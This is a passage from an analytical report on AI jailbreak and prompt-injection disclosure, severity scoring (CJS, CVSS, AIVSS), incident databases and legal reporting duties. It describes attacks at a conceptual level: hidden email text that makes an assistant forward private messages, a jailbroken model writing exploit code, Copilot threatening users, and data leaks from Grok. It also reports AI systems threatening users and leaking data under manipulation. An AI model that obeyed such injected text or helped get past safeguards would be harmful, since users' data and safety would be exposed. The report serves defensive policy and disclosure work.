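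Mindgard says the attack needed neither a jailbreak nor prompt injection, so confusion between those labels didn't cause the delay. But Cursor's reasoning would have worse results if companies applied it to injections, because every indirect injection depends on malicious content that is already in front of the model. The maker of the assistant in case C could then say that the user was responsible for having the stranger's email in the mailbox, even though people can't choose who emails them the way a programmer can choose which projects to open.

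Cursor fixed a second reported flaw faster, but the outcome was similar. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor's command-line agent that let a downloaded project run any command before the agent asked whether the user trusted the project. Manifold Security reported it on 20 July, and Cursor changed the behaviour three days later. Cursor then closed the report as "informative", which means no security impact, and published no advisory.

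Cursor said it closed the report because the user had to open an attacker's project and Manifold hadn't shown a way around Workspace Trust. Manifold answered that the product is meant for opening projects. In 2025, a flaw with the same precondition had received a CVE number and a high severity rating. Manifold also said the agent could still run the command outside its sandbox after the update. With the report closed, the obvious place to address that was gone.

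### A common form for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would let finders report a flaw without first choosing the right label for it. The paper uses "flaw" for conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a safety or security policy or have other undesirable effects. Finders would report all of these on a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing in good faith. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept these reports and give finders legal protection. A shared coordination centre would then pass each report to every affected company and help them agree when to publish.

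The form asks for the versions of the systems involved, the context in which the flaw appeared, a description of the flaw, and the policy the system violated. It also has tags for details such as how severe the flaw is, how common it is and whom it affects. The finder of a security vulnerability would attach a proof of concept. For a flaw that appears only some of the time, the finder could supply examples and statistical evidence instead.

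The fields that best replace the label are the violated policy, the people affected and the systems involved. In case A, the policy belongs to the model developer, so the report should go to the developer's safety team. In case B, the policy belongs to the shop. In case C, the systems field would list both the assistant and the model inside it, and the centre could send the report to both companies. The finder would also have to say who wrote the attacking text and how it reached the model, but wouldn't have to decide whether the attack was a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

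Reporting an injection's measured success rate would be better than applying OpenAI's 50% threshold. A finder could report that an injection succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts, and each company could decide whether that was serious for its product. An email service with millions of users might care about a much lower rate than the maker of a chatbot with no tools.

Some of this now exists. OpenAI's safety programme accepts problems that aren't conventional security vulnerabilities, which is part of what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it excludes most jailbreaks. HackerOne's policy records include a field for an "AI safe harbor". The larger gap is the lack of a shared centre. In the year after the proposal, Guan still had to report the same kind of attack to three companies, which paid different amounts and did not inform the public.

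One objection is that a broad, open system would attract more reports than anyone could read. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty because invalid AI-written submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical. A centre that accepted reports of every kind of flaw for every company would have the same problem on a larger scale, and would probably have to require working evidence before forwarding a report.

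A centre would also hold many working jailbreaks, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into it. It could reduce the danger by sending the full prompt only to affected developers and giving application builders only a description. But those builders would then have trouble testing whether their products were vulnerable, and some might be the only ones able to prevent the harm.

A better reporting form can't make a company accept responsibility, which is the harder problem. Mindgard's report named the product, explained the cause and included a demonstration that HackerOne could reproduce, but Cursor still considered it out of scope.

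## How is the severity of a jailbreak measured?

In June 2026, users lost access to two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks because of a dispute about one jailbreak. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

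The US government learned of Amazon's report and imposed export controls on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Resilient Cyber, the government was concerned that a model that can be jailbroken for offensive hacking is a national security risk if malicious people can use it.

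Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

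These test results come from Anthropic, which badly wanted its model back on sale. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. That judgement is about the safeguards as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether the government came to agree that this jailbreak was minor.

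### What the two sides disagreed about

The Amazon technique was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because it got Fable 5 to do something Anthropic had set filters to block. But Anthropic had deliberately set those filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A large margin stops more dangerous requests, but it also means more harmless answers count as jailbreaks when somebody obtains them. Counting jailbreaks could therefore make a cautious developer look worse than a careless one.

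Anthropic classed the technique as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that gets into the safety margin or sometimes into ambiguous requests. It distinguished this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a class of them. It said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

The word "minor" fits the vulnerability finding better than the exploit code. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic puts finding vulnerabilities in a low-risk category if other tools can already find them, but puts exploit development in a high-risk category that it expects Fable 5 to block. An official could therefore conclude that the Amazon technique had produced something Anthropic meant to block. Anthropic could answer that an exploit Haiku 4.5 can write doesn't help an attacker much, but that measures severity by the attacker's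 gain, while the official would be measuring it by which rule the model broke. According to the June post, the industry had no agreed way to measure an attacker's gain, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

### Anthropic's four criteria

Anthropic proposed a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the same five names for the CVSS bands. Each CJS level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

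Scorers rate a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the points. One criterion is capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that is at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the jailbreak produces many results and only an expert can tell which ones work, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. If the score for capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

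Breadth is the number of targets or kinds of attack a technique works for. A technique that works for only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a technique into a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Knowledge of hacking belongs under capability gain instead.

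Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept confidential, gets zero.

The sum gives a provisional level, which the scorer can raise but not lower. The scorer might raise it, for example, if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no way to block the jailbreak soon.

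Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon technique would score zero for capability gain and so be rated CJS-0. The first criterion is essentially the argument Anthropic had been making to the government.

### What has happened since

Anthropic said in June that it was drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Quartz (2026) described this as a plan for an industry-wide rubric, and also reported a new HackerOne programme for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anthropic published an early draft of the framework in early July and invited criticism.

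Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that in November a wider industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. It covers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's criteria. News items on the Forum's *Publications* page show that it includes OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named as partners in June. The system is still a proposal from the companies whose models it would rate, and it does not bind any regulator.

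### Scoring two jailbreaks

Two hypothetical jailbreaks of the same model show how the criteria work. The first is a narrow jailbreak that gets the model to find one flaw in one file-sharing program, a flaw that other available models usually miss. A skilled user needs dozens of attempts to make it work, and only the person who found the jailbreak and the model's developer know about it. The second is universal, a single prompt that gets expert-level help with everything from writing malware to breaking into networks. It usually works the first time, and somebody has posted it online.

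| Criterion | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak | Nearest CVSS field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Middling: other models usually miss the flaw | 4, the maximum | None |
| Breadth | 0: one vulnerability | Maximum | None |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | Maximum | Attack Complexity, in part |
| Discoverability | 0: confidential | Maximum | Exploit Maturity, in part |
| Result | Towards the bottom of the scale | CJS-4 | 0.0 for both |

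The narrow jailbreak could still be rated higher. If the file-sharing program runs on millions of servers and the flaw lets anyone take them over, the scorer can raise the level because of that one output.

A drawback of adding the scores is that a finder raises a jailbreak's severity by publishing it. If the finder of the universal jailbreak had told only the developer, discoverability would have been zero instead of the maximum, and the total would have been lower, although the prompt would be just as dangerous to anyone who got it. The lower total makes sense as an estimate of how soon an attack will happen. But because publication affects the score, a finder and a developer who are arguing about disclosure may also be arguing about the score.

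According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers of CVSS sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, then used experts' comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. Simple addition, by contrast, gives a point of breadth the same weight as a point of discoverability. Expert comparisons of real jailbreaks could test whether the two should count equally.

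### Why CVSS gives both jailbreaks zero

A CVSS score has two main parts. The first covers how hard the flaw is to exploit, including whether the attacker can work over a network, needs an account or needs a victim to do something. The second covers the damage, which ProperSky's *What the 10 means on a CVSS score* describes as loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The vector strings in a *Quick Reference Cheatsheet* for version 4.0 show three damage fields for the vulnerable system and three for other systems the attack reaches through it.

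The exploitability fields are easy to fill in for the universal jailbreak. The attacker works over the internet, has an ordinary account, and doesn't need anyone else to act. But, as in case A, the attack does no harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. All six damage fields are "none", which makes the score 0.0 however easy the attack is. The narrow jailbreak also scores 0.0 for the same reason, so CVSS doesn't distinguish between the two.

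A jailbreak doesn't reach the eventual victim's computer, so that computer isn't another affected system. The attacker uses the model's advice to carry out a second attack, probably through a different vulnerability that has its own CVSS score.

CVSS rates the flaw itself, so it also has no way to record that a weaker model would have given the same help. CJS rates how much the model helped in finding the flaw. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a real flaw in a widely used logging component that let attackers run code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it in December 2021, when no other tool could, and rates that jailbreak as serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the level is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10, according to the paper *Log4shell*, and a server that still has the flaw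 is in as much danger as before.

A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that the scorer used for comparison. The choice of tools could be contentious. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), published by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests models, measured what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, a new jailbreak of Fable 5 may score lower only because another company's safeguards are worse. Leaving Grok out would overstate what the attacker gains from the new jailbreak.

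### Case C on the two scales

In case C, a stranger's email makes an assistant forward the user's private messages. CVSS fits this case quite well. The attack arrives over the network, is simple, and requires no account on the victim's system. The user only has to ask for a summary of the day's mail, which is classed as passive interaction in version 4.0. The loss of confidentiality is high, and if no other damage is entered, the score is about 7, at the bottom of the high band.

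The same attack scores only CJS-0 on Anthropic's criteria. Forwarding email takes no expertise, and any mail program can do it, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops there. The attacker gained access to somebody's mailbox, but none of the four criteria measures access.

This could mislead a company that used one score for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, though it isn't a fault in a scale designed for jailbreaks. The universal jailbreak is critical on CJS and zero on CVSS, while case C is high on CVSS and zero on CJS. Case B, the late refund, would also be CJS-0, but CVSS could record a small loss of integrity in the shop's accounts.

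The two systems also differ on attacks that reveal a system prompt. Anthropic excludes these from its framework, doesn't try to prevent them and publishes its own system prompts. The REMS flaw, which has a CVE number, revealed a system prompt. Both choices are reasonable, because only the REMS prompt was confidential.

### OWASP's alternative

OWASP has been developing a broader system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026. According to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, AIVSS produces a numerical score and covers jailbreaks, poisoned training data, manipulated models and misaligned agents. It focuses first on OWASP's list of core risks for agents, and the project has connected it to SSVC, the decision tree CISA now uses to set deadlines.

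AIVSS therefore looks more suitable for case C, since the email assistant is an agent with tools. Anthropic's scale measures more precisely whether a jailbroken model provides knowledge about attacking computers that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, a question AIVSS was not designed around. A hospital choosing an assistant would want a score like AIVSS's, while an official deciding whether to restrict a model would want one like Anthropic's.

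Resilient Cyber would like the jailbreak framework to merge with AIVSS or be hosted by another independent body. The main fear is that each developer will have its own scale and everyone else will have to translate between them. But a merged scale would have to keep the two kinds of harm in separate fields, because an average could hide both a universal jailbreak and a leak of someone's emails.

### Who scores, and for which system?

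Resilient Cyber objects that, under the current arrangement, developers would rate flaws in their own models. Software vendors often rate their own flaws with CVSS, but anyone can usually check a vendor's answers against the published description of the flaw. To check a capability gain score, an outsider needs the jailbreak itself and the results of running the same tasks on other models, and developers have good reasons to keep the most dangerous jailbreaks secret.

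People who report jailbreaks already complain about how developers judge severity. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which FAR.AI's head co-wrote, says that developers dispute the severity of findings, grade them against rubrics the finders can't see, and decide alone how long a fix should take. It also points out that Anthropic runs a restricted programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks but a much more open one for cyber (though the cyber programme pays nothing). It argues that outside pressure explains this contrast better than any difference in risk, since the suspension of Fable 5 gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle cyber reports.

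A published scale would let a finder dispute a score on a particular criterion, which is hard to do when the rubric is unseen. It wouldn't settle who decides the final score. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. If the testers also received the jailbreak, they could score it themselves.

Outside organisations already publish measurements of how well models resist attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. For requests about chemical weapons, the estimate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. These figures, like FAR.AI's costs, describe resistance and don't measure how severe a particular jailbreak is once it works. Even a model that rarely breaks could have one catastrophic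 jailbreak, while frequent jailbreaks may do little harm if the model has no dangerous knowledge.

Resilient Cyber also objects that severity depends on what the model can reach. The same technique poses a different risk in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live servers without approval. A developer scoring the technique doesn't know about every product that contains the model, so each application builder would have to adjust the score. Many organisations never adjust CVSS scores this way, and Resilient Cyber expects them to do no better with jailbreaks.

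The four criteria also don't include whether anybody is using the jailbreak, even though CISA concluded that known exploitation should help set the deadlines for ordinary flaws. Anthropic evidently thinks exploitation matters. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and it promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms such a case. A scorer can raise the level because a jailbreak is in use, but that leaves one of the most useful pieces of evidence to the developer's discretion.

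### Vassilev's proof

A severity scale is more useful if jailbreaks keep appearing. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model completely robust to them. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published a proof of a stronger claim in *IEEE Security and Privacy*. According to Resilient Cyber's summary, no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that control what a model may do) can be robust against every adversarial prompt.

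The proof extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that can express basic arithmetic, and that a mechanical procedure can list, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Adding one of those statements as an axiom creates a larger system with other unprovable truths. The corresponding result for guardrails is that adding a rule to stop one prompt always leaves another that gets through.

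Resilient Cyber explains the result by saying that people can phrase a request in infinitely many ways and a finite set of rules can't cover them all. This intuition is helpful but incomplete, because a single rule can cover infinitely many cases, and a filter that blocks every message would be perfectly robust. The theorem must therefore be about guardrails that still let the model do useful work, with requests expressive enough for Gödel's reasoning to hold. How far it applies to a real product depends on how well the product fits those conditions.

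The proof establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find one, how often it would work or what the attacker would get. A developer could make every remaining jailbreak hard to find and nearly useless, and the theorem would still hold. FAR.AI's results suggest how much models can differ in practice. Two models were jailbroken for a few hundred dollars and two others were not under the same conditions, even though the theorem applies to all four.

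A jailbreak is a fixable defect in the sense that a developer can block a particular technique, as Anthropic could with the one in Amazon's report. A customer or regulator can reasonably ask a developer to do this quickly. But nobody can reasonably demand a model with no jailbreaks, or treat the discovery of one as sufficient evidence of careless work. The severity of what gets through and the time the developer takes to respond are better evidence of whether the work was careless.

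The theorem is less relevant to case C, where the builder can limit which addresses the assistant sends mail to. An attacker can rephrase the hidden instructions indefinitely without changing where the mail is supposed to go.

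## What do AI incident databases record?

While severity scores estimate how much harm an attack could do, incident databases are supposed to record harm that has already happened. They can't show whether jailbreaks or prompt injections hurt more people, because two of the best-known databases have no field for either kind of attack and differ in how they treat researchers' demonstrations.

### How an event gets into a database

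The AI Incident Database (AIID) invites anyone to submit news articles or other public documents, even if they aren't sure an event qualifies as an incident. Human editors then decide whether it does. In 2024 the database had over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. An event normally doesn't qualify if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For example, if a jailbroken chatbot writes a scam letter that the fraudster could have copied from a website, the event may not count. This test resembles the capability gain criterion in Anthropic's severity scale.

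The database records a flaw that could cause harm but hasn't yet as an "issue", separately from incidents. Editors should normally exclude demonstrations by security researchers. A failed attack on a real target can still count as near harm, such as when an assistant tried to send someone's mail to an attacker's server that happened to be offline. An attack usually doesn't count if the product's own safeguards stopped it.

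The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that finds events without anyone submitting them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Software labels each event and generates an explanation of the label. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could.

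The same paper sets out a common form that governments could use for incident reports. Perset and colleagues found 88 possible criteria in four existing schemes and reduced them to 29, of which seven are mandatory. They planned to test the form by opening the monitor to public submissions.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports of failures even if they caused no harm. In AVID's *Database*, a report covers one concrete occurrence of a failure, with evidence, and a vulnerability is a failure that recurs. One of its older vulnerabilities is gender bias in a language model, documented in two reports that used different tests. Anyone can submit a report, and AVID's volunteers review it and attach it to a new or existing vulnerability.

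MITRE (2024) bases the case studies in its ATLAS catalogue on real attacks or realistic exercises in which researchers act as attackers. It has since added more than 20 through a project called Secure AI, according to MITRE (2026). In September 2024, MITRE also opened a site where anyone can submit an incident, but it shares the anonymised data only with a group of trusted contributors. SecurityWeek reports that organisations that submit data are considered for membership of this group. This may persuade companies to share more, but the public can't count the incidents they share.

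Of the four, only ATLAS has separate labels for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists direct and indirect prompt injection as subtypes. AVID's own taxonomy begins with security, ethics and performance, though its records can also carry ATLAS labels.

The OECD's entries have fields for the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but the kind of attack appears only in the text. AIID's four main fields record the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor suggest thinking of incidents as misuse, failure or security, but these categories overlap. Atherton and McGregor would put an incident in which someone manipulates a support bot into handing over an account, as happened at Meta, under security.

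### The same four events in each database

The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) describes a fourth event, in which crafted prompts made Copilot adopt a godlike persona, demand obedience and threaten users, including people with post-traumatic stress disorder. None of the other three events (the Chevrolet chatbot, EchoLeak and the August 2026 attack on Grok) is a clear case of harm to people after a user bypassed a model's safeguards.

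In the table, italics mark the treatment that a database's rules suggest, as opposed to an entry it is known to have.

| Event | AIID | OECD monitor | AVID | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet chatbot, 2023 | Incident 622; "Lack of capability or robustness" | No entry found | *Report* | *Direct prompt injection* |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Two press reports, no incident shown | No entry found | *Report or vulnerability, imported from the CVE record* | *Indirect prompt injection* |
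| Attack on Grok, 2026 | *Issue* | Incident; harm to human or fundamental rights | *Report* | *Indirect prompt injection* |
| Copilot's threats, 2024 | *Incident, if the distress is well documented* | Entry describing psychological distress | *Report* | *Direct prompt injection, then jailbreak* |

The two missing entries could exist under titles that don't use the obvious names. Even so, EchoLeak and the Grok attack show how far the thresholds differ. Both used outside text to make an assistant leak data, and the evidence for both came from researchers. AIID holds BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), which reports that Microsoft found no evidence of real-world exploitation, and Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025). It shows no incident attached to either article, which fits the rule against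 counting demonstrations.

By contrast, the OECD labels *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) an incident because the harm is "actual and ongoing". SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) attributes the attack to Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, and reports that Grok was still vulnerable two months after its maker learned of the flaw. This is good evidence of continuing danger, but it doesn't show that anyone stole a user's data.

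The OECD's explanation also lists passwords among the stolen data, although the entry's summary doesn't. SC Media mentions a stolen password only in connection with a separate attack on Copilot that week, so the software may have confused the two attacks.

The AI Incident Database's Chevrolet entry, *Incident 622*, lists General Motors, OpenAI and the chatbot company Fullpath as developers; General Motors, the dealership and ChatGPT as deployers; and General Motors and the dealership as harmed parties. The visitor who wrote the prompt is in none of these fields. A machine classification lists the AI as the main cause and the intent as "Unintentional", even though the visitor manipulated the chatbot, according to the entry's description.

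The visitor could arguably have been listed as a deployer, because Atherton and McGregor allow users and attackers in that field. But the field would then include both the dealership that put the bot on its website and the person who tricked it, and someone counting incidents by deployer could not tell which of the two was responsible.

### Ten events under two definitions

Suppose the press reports ten attacks over two years. In the first year, one is like case A (a user gets forbidden content from a plain chatbot), three are like case B (a customer gets a shop's bot to break the shop's rules) and one is like case C (a stranger's email makes an assistant forward private messages). In the second year, one is like case A, one is like case B and three are like case C, including two researchers' demonstrations.

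Two analysts count the prompt injections and call everything else a jailbreak. The first follows Damianakis and Psounis and counts text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user, which includes cases B and C. The second follows Iyer and colleagues and counts only text that arrives through outside data, which includes only case C. Both analysts blame the user for a jailbreak and the application builder for an injection. This rule is crude, but a reader who has only the label might well apply it too.

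| Definition of injection | Injections, year 1 | Injections, year 2 | Events blamed on builders | Events blamed on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides an application's or user's instructions | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Arrives through outside data | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| First definition, without demonstrations | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second definition, without demonstrations | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The first analyst reports that injections are steady and blames mostly builders, while the second reports that injections have tripled and blames mostly users. If both leave out the demonstrations, the first finds that injections have halved and the second finds no change. Under OWASP's definition, all ten events would be injections, five in each year.

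Ten events are too few to establish a trend, but a larger collection would have the same problem if its mix of cases changed over time. The choice could also affect insurance prices, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. An insurer that relied on the first analyst might charge application builders more than one that relied on the second, even though both analysts counted the same events.

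The people who run incident databases must also decide what counts as one event. Atherton and McGregor would often treat a coordinated campaign as a single incident. An injection sent to 10,000 mailboxes could therefore count as one incident, while separate attacks by ten unrelated customers on ten shops would count as ten.

### What gets counted and what stays hidden

A database built from news reports reflects what journalists find interesting as well as what happens. A flaw in a famous chatbot is news, but a small shop that loses money because of its support bot may never tell a reporter. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes over time. Atherton and McGregor warn that AIID probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting.

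Security companies publicise their demonstrations, so a news monitor can find them easily. In the OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), the generated explanation reads: "Even though no exploitation was confirmed, the vulnerability itself constitutes an incident." Under the OECD's own definitions, this was a hazard. The explanation in the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) assumes that attackers exploited the flaw before Microsoft patched it, but the entry's summary mentions only that a security company discovered the flaw and Microsoft patched it.

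Databases treat jailbreaks the same way. Two days after Grok-4's release, researchers at the company NeuralTrust got it to write instructions for illegal activities. The OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025) treats those outputs as realised harm, though the only harm it describes is that somebody might follow the instructions.

The monitor's software also sometimes classifies the same event inconsistently. For the OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), it classified the harm as having already happened based on one article and as only plausible based on another.

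A count that includes demonstrations partly measures how many researchers are looking for flaws. That is acceptable in ATLAS, whose users want to know which attacks work, but it is a serious fault in a count of harm, because a product could appear to hurt more people after its maker invited more testing.

Excluding demonstrations leaves a different bias, because harm from jailbreaks is especially hard to identify. Suppose a fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write letters that cheat pensioners. The victims have the letters, but only the fraudster and the chatbot's provider have the conversation. An editor who doesn't know about the jailbreak might record the case as an AI-assisted scam, or leave it out of the database as an ordinary scam.

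An injection more often leaves evidence outside the model developer's records. In case C, the stranger's email is still in the victim's mailbox, and the attack on Cline came in through a public problem report. Investigators may still miss such evidence, but they don't depend entirely on the developer to find it. Public records could therefore make injections look like a larger share of the harm than they are.

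Some of the missing evidence is in companies' private logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that incident reports about agents rely mostly on public data, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browser history. Without these, an outsider may not be able to tell whether an assistant forwarded a message because of a prompt injection in hidden text or by accident, because it misunderstood its user.

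### Recording the facts first

An incident database could record who wrote the text, whose rule the model broke, what the system did and who was harmed, and leave out the label, as Longpre and colleagues' form for reporting flaws does. Analysts could then derive whichever label they needed. In the Chevrolet case, a visitor wrote the text, the rule was the dealership's, and the chatbot agreed in writing to a sale. Those facts make it a direct prompt injection under most of the definitions.

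Iyer and colleagues' definition depends on how the text reached the model. Knowing who wrote the text doesn't settle this, as Ryu and colleagues' attack through a victim's own ChatGPT settings shows. A record therefore needs a fifth fact, the route the text took, and should also state whether the event was a demonstration. With those two additions, both analysts in the example could have produced all four rows of the table from the same data.

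People may not be willing to fill in another form. AVID says almost all of its early submitters of vulnerabilities found a long form burdensome, and it has since built a tool that drafts a report from a single web address. Six short fields are much less work than the OECD's 29 criteria, but some of the answers are hard to get. The victim in case C may know only that private messages leaked, and the customer in case B may not know the shop's rule.

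Submitters should therefore be able to answer "unknown", and the application builder should be able to add facts later. The builder might be reluctant, because the logs could contain customers' private messages or a working attack, and an admission about whose rule failed could be used against it in court. The public record could be limited to broad answers, such as "outsider" or "the shop's rule", with the logs kept in a restricted system like MITRE's. People without access to the logs would then have to trust whoever had checked the public answers against them.

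Adding labels afterwards could take fairly little work. The AI Incident Database has a tool that uses a version of Anthropic's Claude to classify incidents, and its developers want to be able to apply new taxonomies to old records. The OECD's mistakes suggest that software can be unreliable at inferring harm from a news article. It would need to infer less if the submitter had already stated that only the researchers' test accounts were affected.

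The facts will sometimes be disputed too. When Copilot threatened its users, the rule it broke could have come from the model's safety training or from Microsoft's system prompt, and only the companies involved could say which. An accurate record would list the rule's source as "unknown", and an analyst using that field to separate jailbreaks from injections would have to leave the event out of both counts.

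## Which incidents must a company report by law?

Reporting to a public incident database is voluntary, but several laws in the European Union and the United States require companies to report certain events. These duties depend mainly on whether the event harmed someone, gave someone access to data or systems, or involved an attacker exploiting a flaw in a product. None of them depends on whether the event was a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

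| Law | Who must report | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or in some cases the AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and hardware sold in the EU | The national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |
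| GDPR | The organisation that decides how to use the personal data | The data protection authority, and sometimes the people affected | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
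| SEC rule on cyber incidents | Companies listed in the US | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days after deciding that the incident is material |

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists them:

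- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A jailbreak that only produces a forbidden recipe is therefore not a serious incident, but it may become one if the user poisons somebody with the recipe.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. One, Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change that date. However, the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December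 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

On the most natural reading, Article 73 requires no reports until the first of those dates, because no system legally counts as high-risk before then. Systems on the market by the relevant date will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

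Cases A, B and C don't involve high-risk systems. David C's example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV comes closer, because hiring is a high-risk use, but one applicant who tricks the software probably wouldn't cause a serious incident. Under the Commission's draft, an infringement of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale, such as when a hiring system excludes people by ethnicity.

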